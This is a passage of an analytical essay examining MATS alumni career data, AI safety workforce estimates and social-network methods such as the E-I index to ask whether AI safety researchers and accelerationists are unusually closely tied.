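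The commenter is probably Ryan Kidd, MATS's co-executive director. In a 2023 post for MATS, Kidd valued one additional typical safety researcher as highly as five to ten additional capabilities researchers. The commenter revises that number to about 100, and says the 8-to-1 ratio comes from "longitudinal" career data, which follow the same people over time. The commenter knows the data well but gives no head counts and doesn't define a safety role, so outsiders can't check the ratio.

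A ratio of 8 to 1 means that one in nine people in safety or capabilities roles, or about 11 percent, works on capabilities. This is much higher than 1.4 percent, partly because the 1.4 percent is a share of everyone who answered the survey, including independent researchers and people who had left AI. Of the 36 respondents employed in either safety or capabilities, one (2.8 percent) worked on capabilities.

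The remaining gap could be partly luck. If one in nine employed alumni had been in capabilities work in 2024, a random group of 36 would have included at most one of them about 8 percent of the time. The career data probably also cover alumni who ignore surveys, and they are more recent, so people had more time to change jobs and several more programmes had finished. The true rate may therefore have risen since 2024, or the survey figure may have been too low from the start.

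If 75 percent of alumni work in safety, and there are eight of them for every one who works on capabilities, then roughly 9 percent of all alumni work on capabilities. MATS had trained 446 people by the start of 2026, so that would be about 40 people, or an average of five for each of its first eight programmes. In 2023 Kidd thought it very unlikely that a programme would produce even one to five typical capabilities researchers, although the programmes have grown a good deal since then.

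Some of these 40 might have gone into capabilities work anyway. Kidd pointed out in 2023 that the typical participant was already a graduate student in machine learning, computer science, mathematics or physics, and would probably have worked in AI without MATS. MATS also paid less than an industry internship, partly to deter people who only wanted a way into the industry. Someone who spends one summer on safety and then takes the job they would have taken anyway has made a much smaller move than Aschenbrenner, who had worked in the safety circle for years.

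### An unreliable analysis of the 2025 survey

MATS surveyed its alumni again in the third quarter of 2025, and 123 people replied. An unsigned web page analysing MATS admissions and alumni data, apparently written for MATS staff, breaks down 106 of the replies by programme. In that breakdown, between 50 and 100 percent of respondents work at a frontier lab, depending on the programme. The average, weighted by number of replies, is 81 percent.

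This is hard to believe. In the same table, 83 to 100 percent of each group work at an AI safety organisation, or 95 percent overall. For both averages to be right, at least 81 of the 106 people would have to be in both categories. That could happen if the analyst counted labs as safety organisations, but according to the summary below the table, only "50–80%+" worked at safety nonprofits or companies. The summary also ranks new skills below professional contacts as a benefit of MATS, although more respondents named skills (32) than contacts (24).

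MATS's own recruitment material suggests a lower figure for the labs. According to a call for its ninth programme, more than 200 MATS alumni were at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, the UK AI Security Institute, RAND, Redwood Research, METR, Apollo Research and other organisations. Of those named, only the first three are frontier labs. It seems more likely that survey answers were miscategorised than that four-fifths of alumni joined a lab. The survey was also voluntary, so even a correct table would over-represent people who had stayed in touch with MATS.

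### Safety staff at frontier labs

Counting alumni at the labs as working in safety involves the same judgment. In the 2024 survey, alumni classified their own work, and MATS told a reader that those on labs' safety teams generally chose alignment or control. Some of them also chose capabilities.

MATS treats a job at a lab as an ordinary next step. Its new residency for experienced researchers is meant partly for MATS alumni who are "temporarily unable to join a frontier lab". One respondent to the 2024 survey was about to join Evan Hubinger's Anthropic team, which deliberately builds models with dangerous traits to study them. The respondent hoped the research would inform safety policy, but also mentioned savings and experience with a lab's engineering.

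This is a safety job if judged by its direct aim. Kidd has made the best case for doubting that the distinction between safety and capabilities work means much. "All safety work is capabilities work," Kidd said in *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, a January 2026 episode of The Cognitive Revolution. Kidd argued that once RLHF had made models do what users wanted, people wanted more capable models. Kidd could imagine safety research avoiding this effect only if a perfectly loyal team did it in secret with enormous resources.

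Taken literally, Kidd's remark would count every MATS graduate in a safety job as a capabilities researcher, so it can't be used to show who has moved from safety to capabilities work. His argument is more useful as a reason to ask how much each kind of safety work speeds up AI. Kidd thinks, for instance, that outside researchers can do excellent work on interpretability (the study of what goes on inside models) using models well behind the frontier.

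Invented numbers can illustrate the effect of classification. Suppose 80 alumni work in safety and 10 in capabilities, matching the 8 to 1 ratio, and 30 of the 80 are on safety teams at frontier labs.

| How the 30 lab safety staff count | Safety | Capabilities | Capabilities share |
|---|---|---|---|
| As safety | 80 | 10 | 11% |
| Not at all | 50 | 10 | 17% |
| As capabilities | 50 | 40 | 44% |

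The same 90 careers can therefore support a claim that one in nine people has crossed over or that nearly half have. The highest figure would include careers like Neel Nanda's if all lab jobs are counted as capabilities work, even though Nanda describes a career spent on safety and interpretability. In *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, Nanda recalls nearly accepting a job at the trading firm Jane Street, then doing three safety internships instead and joining Anthropic, where Chris Olah was a mentor. Nanda now works at Google DeepMind.

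For an outside estimate, *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, Clay looked up more than 600 people from MATS and eight other fellowships and found that around 80 percent still worked in AI safety. In reply to a reader's question, Clay estimated that 4.5 percent, or around 30 people, worked at a frontier lab but were not explicitly on a safety team. This is about half the 9 percent that MATS's figures imply, but several of the other fellowships train people for policy work, and their graduates are less likely to be able to train models. Clay also produced the figures quickly, partly with AI tools, and judged by eye who worked in safety.

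### The size of the safety workforce

Thirty or forty people are a noticeable loss to a small field. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that about 1,100 people work full-time on AI safety, 600 in technical research and 500 in policy, advocacy and other non-technical work. The same writer's earlier estimate was 400 in 2022.

The writer listed organisations and guessed the size of each from its staff page, LinkedIn profiles and publications. The guesses for technical research include 40 people at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind and 15 at OpenAI. One reader thought Google DeepMind's safety team alone had more than 40 people, and another was surprised by how low the numbers for the labs were. The writer agreed that they might be too low and added that the method also misses people who work on safety only some of the time. A third reader noticed that the writer's new figures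 for past years were consistently higher than the old ones, and calculated that the current total might be 50 to 100 percent too low.

MATS's figures also suggest an undercount. If 75 percent of the 446 people it had trained by early 2026 were in safety jobs, that would be about 335 people, or 30 percent of the estimated workforce. One programme may have supplied that much of the field, but a workforce larger than 1,100 seems more plausible.

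If the growth from 400 to 1,100 is real, at least 700 of the people in the field in 2025, or 64 percent, had joined within three years, and most of them have had little time to leave. All the MATS percentages also show where people work at one moment, so they miss anyone who tried capabilities work and came back. For both reasons, the percentages are not directly comparable to yearly turnover at AI firms in general.

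### Jobs and opinions

These figures don't measure how many people began to campaign for faster AI. MATS asked its alumni about their work, and a job title reveals little about a person's politics. Jacob Coxon did pretraining at Anthropic, the same kind of work as two of the alumni in the 2024 survey, and then resigned to warn the public about it. Kidd believes that someone has to build AGI because the commercial pressure is too strong to stop. That may sound accelerationist, but Kidd also calls the current race between the labs "very reckless" and wants governments to slow it down.

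The third alumnus worked at def/acc, an incubator that belongs to the investment firm Entrepreneur First. Its name, short for defensive accelerationism, is the closest thing to accelerationism in the survey. Supporters of def/acc want to speed up technologies that protect people, which is much closer to Vitalik Buterin's position than to Verdon's.

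## Whether the ties exceed those within other industries

About one in nine MATS alumni with jobs in either safety or capabilities works on capabilities, but we can't tell whether that is a lot without knowing how often people in comparable fields make such moves. Shared homes, investors and conferences likewise support the claim of a single milieu only if the AI safety circle and accelerationists have more of them than two rival groups in the same industry and city normally would.

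### What random mixing would produce

The simplest baseline is that people choose their contacts regardless of which side they are on. Accelerationists should then make up the same share of a safety researcher's ties as of all the people the researcher could have met.

In an invented example, 1,000 people work on AI or argue about it in public, including 200 in the safety circle and 50 accelerationists. If ties formed at random, a safety researcher would have about 5 percent of their ties with accelerationists, who are 50 of the 999 other people. But 400 of the 1,000 live in the Bay Area, including 40 of the accelerationists. If a safety researcher there knows only people who live in the area, the expected share doubles to 40/399, or about 10 percent.

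Suppose a survey of safety researchers in the Bay Area finds that 8 percent of their ties go to accelerationists. That is 60 percent more than we would expect using the whole AI world as the baseline, but 20 percent less than we would expect using the Bay Area. A critic could report an excess and a sceptic a shortfall, both with correct arithmetic.

The right comparison pool depends on the question. The Bay Area pool is better for testing whether the two circles seek each other out, because it accounts for the fact that people who live in the same city will meet anyway. But if members of both circles moved to San Francisco because they were convinced that AI was about to change everything, then living there is a product of the shared milieu, not a separate explanation for their ties. Adjusting for location would then remove part of the effect that the critics want to measure. A careful study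 would therefore report results for several pools and explain what each one leaves out.

### The E-I index

Comparing one network with another is easier with a single number. The E-I index, which David Krackhardt and Robert Stern introduced in 1988, compares a group's external ties (*E*) with its internal ones (*I*):

E-I index = (*E* − *I*) / (*E* + *I*)

The index runs from −1, when every tie is within the group, to +1, when every tie is with someone outside it. If safety researchers name 300 contacts in their own circle and 100 accelerationists, the index is (100 − 300)/400, or −0.5.

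An index of zero is neutral only when the groups are about the same size. In the example with 1,000 people, each member of the safety circle could know 199 others in the circle and 50 accelerationists, so random mixing would give an index of (50 − 199)/249, or −0.60. The researchers who scored −0.5 would therefore know slightly more accelerationists than expected by chance, even though their score looks insular. An accelerationist could know 49 allies and 200 safety people, so random mixing would give accelerationists an index of +0.61. Even if nobody has any preference, a small group tends to look outgoing and a large one inward-looking.

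When researchers use the index to compare two camps, it also leaves out everyone who belongs to neither. Someone with 12 friends in the safety circle, 4 in the accelerationist circle and 84 in neither scores −0.5, the same as someone with only the first 16 friends. Most lab employees belong to neither circle, so this could matter a great deal.

### Opposing camps on Twitter

Nobody has published an E-I index for the safety circle and accelerationists, or a count of follows between them on X. Researchers have calculated the index for other disputes. In *Are we always in strife?*, Nasim, Weber and colleagues (2022) studied Twitter accounts that took sides in Australia's 2017 postal vote on same-sex marriage. Their follow network included 2,973 accounts that had used only the "vote yes" hashtag and 3,417 that had used only "vote no". The index was −0.84, which means that only about 8 percent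 of the ties linked accounts in different groups. Since the two groups were nearly equal in size, random mixing would have given a figure close to zero.

Results differed for other kinds of tie. When the same accounts discussed the 2019 federal election, "yes" accounts retweeted one another 55,792 times and "no" accounts 2,359 times. Yet "no" accounts mentioned "yes" accounts more often than they mentioned their own side. A researcher could therefore make the camps look separate by counting retweets or in constant contact by counting mentions.

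A study of the climate debate offers a better baseline than zero. In *Quantifying the structure of controversial discussions with unsupervised methods*, Kolic, Aguirre-López and colleagues (2022) collected 41.8 million tweets from 2019 and selected the 50 accounts that were most often among the week's most retweeted. For each pair of accounts, they measured how much the two audiences also retweeted the same lesser-known people. They then calculated a version of the E-I index from these overlaps. Its value is −0.83 when the sign is reversed to match the formula above.

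To find out what chance would produce, they kept the network as it was and shuffled the labels "believer" and "sceptic" among the accounts. With shuffled labels the index averaged −0.23, much closer to zero than the actual index. About 8.5 percent of the actual overlap ran between the camps, compared with about 38.5 percent under shuffled labels. This method controls for group size and the popularity of each account, and it would work just as well for AI.

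The camps stayed apart even though only about 10 percent of believers and 8 percent of sceptics remained in their camp's network from one week to the next. A division or connection between groups can therefore last even when the relationships between particular people do not.

Contact between camps can also be one-sided or hostile. *Polarizing Tweets on Climate Change* covers 15,640 believers and 2,170 disbelievers who tweeted during the United Nations climate talks of late 2018. If people had mixed at random, 88 percent of the disbelievers' messages would have gone to believers, but both groups mostly talked among themselves. When people mentioned someone from the other side, that person seldom mentioned them back.

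Tyagi, Uyheng and Carley (2020), in *Affective Polarization in Online Climate Change Discourse on Twitter*, separated friendly ties from hostile ones. They classified the mentions and replies in 100 weeks of climate tweets as positive or negative, calculated an E-I index for each kind and subtracted the positive index from the negative one. A group whose friendly ties were mostly internal (−0.7) and whose hostile ties were slightly more often external (+0.1) would score 0.8. Climate change disbelievers were more hostile to believers than believers were to them. The software chose the right camp for about 82 percent of the 1,000 users the team checked by hand, so the difference is approximate.

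These Twitter studies show how to measure separation, but their index values are a poor guide to AI. They cover thousands or millions of people, most of whom had nothing in common except the topic. Accelerationists and safety researchers often work in the same industry and live near one another. We should expect them to be less separate than climate believers and sceptics, so an index of −0.5 for the two AI circles would not show that they are unusually close.

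### Research communities in AI

AI safety and AI ethics are a closer comparison, since both consist largely of professionals who publish at the same conferences. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller) covers 6,442 papers on safety or ethics from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025. It found that 83.1 percent of coauthorship ties were within one field (an E-I index of −0.66). The two fields had similar numbers of specialists, so if coauthors had been paired at random, nearly half of the ties would have been between the fields.

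Two factions of an industry can therefore have few ties to each other. But the figure probably exaggerates the gap, because Roytburg and Miller classified authors by the keywords in their papers. Two people who write a safety paper together are both more likely to be classified as safety researchers, so coauthorship itself helps give them matching labels. Shuffling the labels removes this effect, which makes the real network look more divided by comparison.

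Their other results suggest a milder separation. Following co-authors for up to five steps from a safety author reached 16.9 percent of ethics authors, about a fifth less than the 21.5 percent reached when the labels were shuffled. Of the 4,564 authors with at least two papers in the collection, 51 percent had used keywords from both fields. Anyone studying safety and accelerationism would have to decide how to classify similar people in the middle, such as the founder of a group house who still calls himself an effective altruist but worries mainly about regulation.

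The small number of people bridging the two circles, whom Richard Ngo called "the handful of people", is not in itself a sign that the circles are unusually far apart or unusually close. In most networks, a few very well-connected people lie on many of the shortest routes between any two groups. In the study, the best-connected 1 percent of authors, about 46 people, lay on 58.0 percent of the shortest routes between safety and ethics. With shuffled labels, the figure was still 52.9 percent.

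*What holds AI safety together?*, a project by social science doctoral students, mapped only the safety field. It covers 200 papers by 1,815 authors at 363 institutions. More than 95 percent of the authors are connected in a single network. The frontier labs are more inward-looking than universities and nonprofits, although each lab produces more papers. Authors who had listed different employers on different papers made up less than a tenth of the total, but more than 60 percent of the top quarter when ranked by how often they lie on the paths between other authors.

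It takes very few ties to create a single connected network, so finding one is not strong evidence of a close community. If people chose their contacts at random and had three each on average, about 94 percent of them would be in one connected network. In the students' map, a paper with ten authors also creates 45 ties. The students chose the papers by hand, partly from reading lists that safety researchers had compiled, and readers urged them to add several hundred more. The map is useful for finding who links universities to labs, but it does not include accelerationists as a group, so it cannot show how close the two circles are.

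### Job moves in AI and elsewhere

Career ties between the two circles need to be compared with ordinary job changes in the labour market. *Job-Hopping in Silicon Valley* (Fallick, Fleischman and Rebitzer, 2006) found that college-educated men in the computer industry changed employers more often in Silicon Valley than in computer clusters outside California. One likely reason is that California courts generally refuse to enforce contracts that stop employees from joining a competitor.

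Frequent moves make shared employers much more common. Suppose an industry has 20 equally large companies and people choose among them at random. Two people who have each worked at one company have a 5 percent chance of having worked at the same one. If each has worked at three, the chance that they share at least one is about 40 percent. Two factions in Silicon Valley will therefore share many former employers even if they dislike each other, and this would look suspicious in a comparison with the average American industry. Fallick and colleagues' data are two decades old and cover only men, so they support the general point better than any particular figure for AI today.

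Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Interfirm AI Talent Flow Networks through Online Professional Profiles*, compared AI workers with other workers. They used a database of about 535 million employment records to follow moves between listed companies in the United States, Europe and Southeast Asia from 2010 to 2022. They counted someone as an AI worker if the title or description of the job that person was leaving contained one of 213 terms.

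For each sector, Li and colleagues asked where its AI workers would have gone if they had moved like its other workers. They then calculated

(actual moves − expected moves) / √(expected moves).

If 1,000 AI workers leave banks, and 20 percent of the banks' other leavers join technology firms, the expected number of AI workers joining technology firms is 200. If 300 join, the result is the excess of 100 divided by √200, or about 7. In the United States, technology firms attracted more AI workers from every sector than expected.

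The study also casts doubt on whether hiring in AI is exceptionally closed. In 2022 the tenth of firms that hired the most AI workers made 73.0 percent of all AI hires, up from 55.8 percent in 2010, but the equivalent share for other workers was about 83 percent. The most central American firms also changed more often in AI, where 72.6 percent kept their place from one year to the next, compared with 90.5 percent for other workers. Part of that difference may be noise, since AI workers make far fewer of the job moves and a few hires can change a firm's rank.

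The study leaves out OpenAI and Anthropic, the companies that matter most here, because they were not listed during those years, and its data stop just as ChatGPT came out. It also has no data on anyone's opinions. Researchers could still use its method to follow people who leave safety teams and compare them with people who leave similar jobs, such as computer security, where employees are also paid to find the dangers in what their colleagues build. If one in nine of the people who left security jobs also went on to build products, the MATS figure would look ordinary.

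### From ties to a shared ideology

Even a clear excess of ties would not prove that the two circles think alike. Friends tend to agree, partly because people choose like-minded friends and partly because friends influence each other. But a landlord, an employer or a venture fund can connect two people without either happening. Rivals in a trade, like opposing lawyers, often know each other well because their work keeps bringing them together. For example, Matt Perault and Alex Bores, who are political opponents, both spoke at The Curve.

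The strength of the inference depends on how much more likely the ties are if the two groups share an ideology. Suppose that two groups with a common ideology would have this many ties 90 percent of the time, and that two ordinary rival groups in one city would have them 60 percent of the time. Someone who initially thought the two explanations equally likely should then raise the probability of a shared ideology from 50 percent to only 0.9/(0.9 + 0.6), or 60 percent.

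Researchers in AI safety and AI ethics seem able to write papers together without discussing what divides their fields. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, collected 3,555 papers from the two fields and used an AI model to score how far each paper engaged with the other field's positions. They classified 95.4 percent as disengaged. Yet about 17 percent of the collaborations in Roytburg and Miller's network crossed between the fields. The two collections differ, so the percentages are not directly comparable.

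A lack of ties doesn't prove disagreement. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found that both fields worry about opaque systems, results that others can't reproduce and weak governance, although their papers rarely mention each other's arguments.

Some claims about a shared milieu don't depend on personal ties. *Existential Conversations with Large Language Models* (2024) places LessWrong in a "wider networked culture" that discusses AI growing exponentially more powerful. It also includes accelerationism and hyperstition, the idea that a fiction can make itself come true, in that culture. One of its examples is Nous Research, which describes itself as "The AI Accelerator Company". This reasonably describes who talks about what, but if taking exponential AI seriously is enough to belong to the culture, both circles belong by definition, regardless of how many of their members have met.

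Ties that outlast a shared workplace would be stronger evidence. If a safety researcher and an accelerationist met at work and remained close after one of them changed jobs and moved to another city, their shared workplace would not explain why the friendship lasted, though they might simply enjoy arguing with each other.

### Why an ordinary milieu might still matter

Critics can argue that the ties are a problem even if they are no closer than those in other industries. Many industries are run by small groups of people who know one another, and outsiders have good reason to object to that in banking or defence as well, because it limits who is heard.

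Fletcher and Khan make a version of this argument about the frontier labs, suggesting that when the same few people move from lab to lab, the labs come to design and test models, collect data and talk about safety in similar ways. They also think the labs have too few people trained in subjects like developmental psychology and the study of ecosystems. They offer the French lab Mistral as a partial counterexample. Its founders came from Google DeepMind and Meta, where the research chief Yann LeCun doubted that ever larger language models would lead to general intelligence. Fletcher and Khan describe Mistral as more open and more economical with computing power than its American rivals, but they aren't sure whether it has chosen a different approach or just has less money.

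The argument also extends to politics. A legislator who hears from one safety researcher and one accelerationist may believe they have heard both sides, but both witnesses probably think AI will soon transform the world and disagree about how fast to let it happen. The legislator may not hear from someone whose main concern is software that wrongly cuts off a family's benefits. Molly White's warning against treating the debate as two-sided is about this danger, and it would hold even if the witnesses had never met.

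This is the critics' best reply, but it needs evidence of who gets heard, such as witness lists, grants, seats on advisory boards and quotations in the press, rather than follow networks and lists of housemates. There is little evidence that the safety circle has crowded out its rivals in academic publishing. In Roytburg and Miller's collection, 45.9 percent of the papers were purely about ethics and 44.6 percent purely about safety. But the balance could be very different for large grants and meetings with ministers, which are much harder to get than a publication.

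### The study that is missing

To establish how closely the two circles are tied, a study would first have to decide who belongs to each. Huynh, Tian and Rodríguez (2026), in *Group Dynamics of Engagement with AI Topics on Bluesky*, used "starter packs", lists of recommended accounts that Bluesky users make for newcomers. They sorted the lists by name and description, which gave them 349 pro-AI activists and 588 anti-AI activists. The average pro-AI activist followed about 34 of the other 348 (10 percent), while the average anti-AI activist followed about 35 of the other 587 (6 percent). These figures would be a useful baseline for judging follows between the two groups, but the researchers analysed each group's network separately and did not report how many follows ran between them.

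Starter packs have a weakness as a test of membership, because people are likely to recommend accounts they already know. Membership would then depend partly on ties, as it did in the study of co-authors. It would be better to have two readers classify people by their public arguments over a fixed period, without being told who those people know. The readers would need categories for people in neither circle and for people who seem to belong to both. The period needs to be fixed because people such as Yudkowsky change their minds.

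The researchers should draw the sample from a complete list that they compile before looking for any ties. The list could cover everyone employed on a certain date by the AI labs, safety organisations, AI start-ups and technology investors of the Bay Area. Accelerationists are so few that the researchers would probably have to include all of them and take a random sample of everyone else. To have an 80 percent chance of distinguishing a true share of 8 percent from a baseline of 10 percent, they would need about 1,700 ties. If each person named 20 contacts, they would need at least 85 respondents from the safety circle, and in practice considerably more, because friends tend to name the same people.

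Each kind of tie needs its own count, since the Australian study got different answers from retweets and mentions.

| Tie | Where to find it | What else to record |
|---|---|---|
| Follows and blocks | Public data, where the network allows it | Direction, and whether the other person follows back |
| Replies and mentions | Public posts | Whether they are friendly or hostile |
| Shared employer | Career profiles | Dates, team and size of the company |
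| Shared investor | Company filings and announcements | Size of the stake and of the whole portfolio |
| Shared home or close friendship | Confidential survey | How the two people met, and whether they are still in touch |

A few very active people or forums can distort the totals. Zhang and colleagues found that toxic posts in the largest anti-AI forums on Reddit most often attacked people who support AI. But when they gave every forum equal weight, such attacks made up 36.8 percent of toxic posts in anti-AI forums, not significantly different from the share in pro-AI forums. A study of the two AI circles should report both how many ties exist and how many people have at least one, because a few people could account for most of the ties.

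The last choice is which pair of groups to use for comparison. Within AI, the obvious pair is safety and ethics, because Torres's imagined map put EA much closer to accelerationism than to AI ethics. If the map also describes social life, safety researchers should have many more acquaintances among accelerationists than among ethics researchers, after adjusting for each group's size and where its members live.

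Comparing the two AI circles with a pair of opposing groups in another industry would show whether their ties are unusual. *What holds AI safety together?*, a student paper, raised a similar question when a reader suggested comparing safety research with capabilities research. The students thought this would make a richer story but would be less useful for finding out whether their field's structure was typical. They had originally considered a comparison with a different area of computer science or blockchain research. For the two AI circles, one candidate is biotechnology in Boston, where researchers could compare scientists who want to ban the editing of human embryos with entrepreneurs who want to offer it. If those two groups shared as many homes, employers and investors as the AI factions do, the critics would have to base their case on who gets heard.
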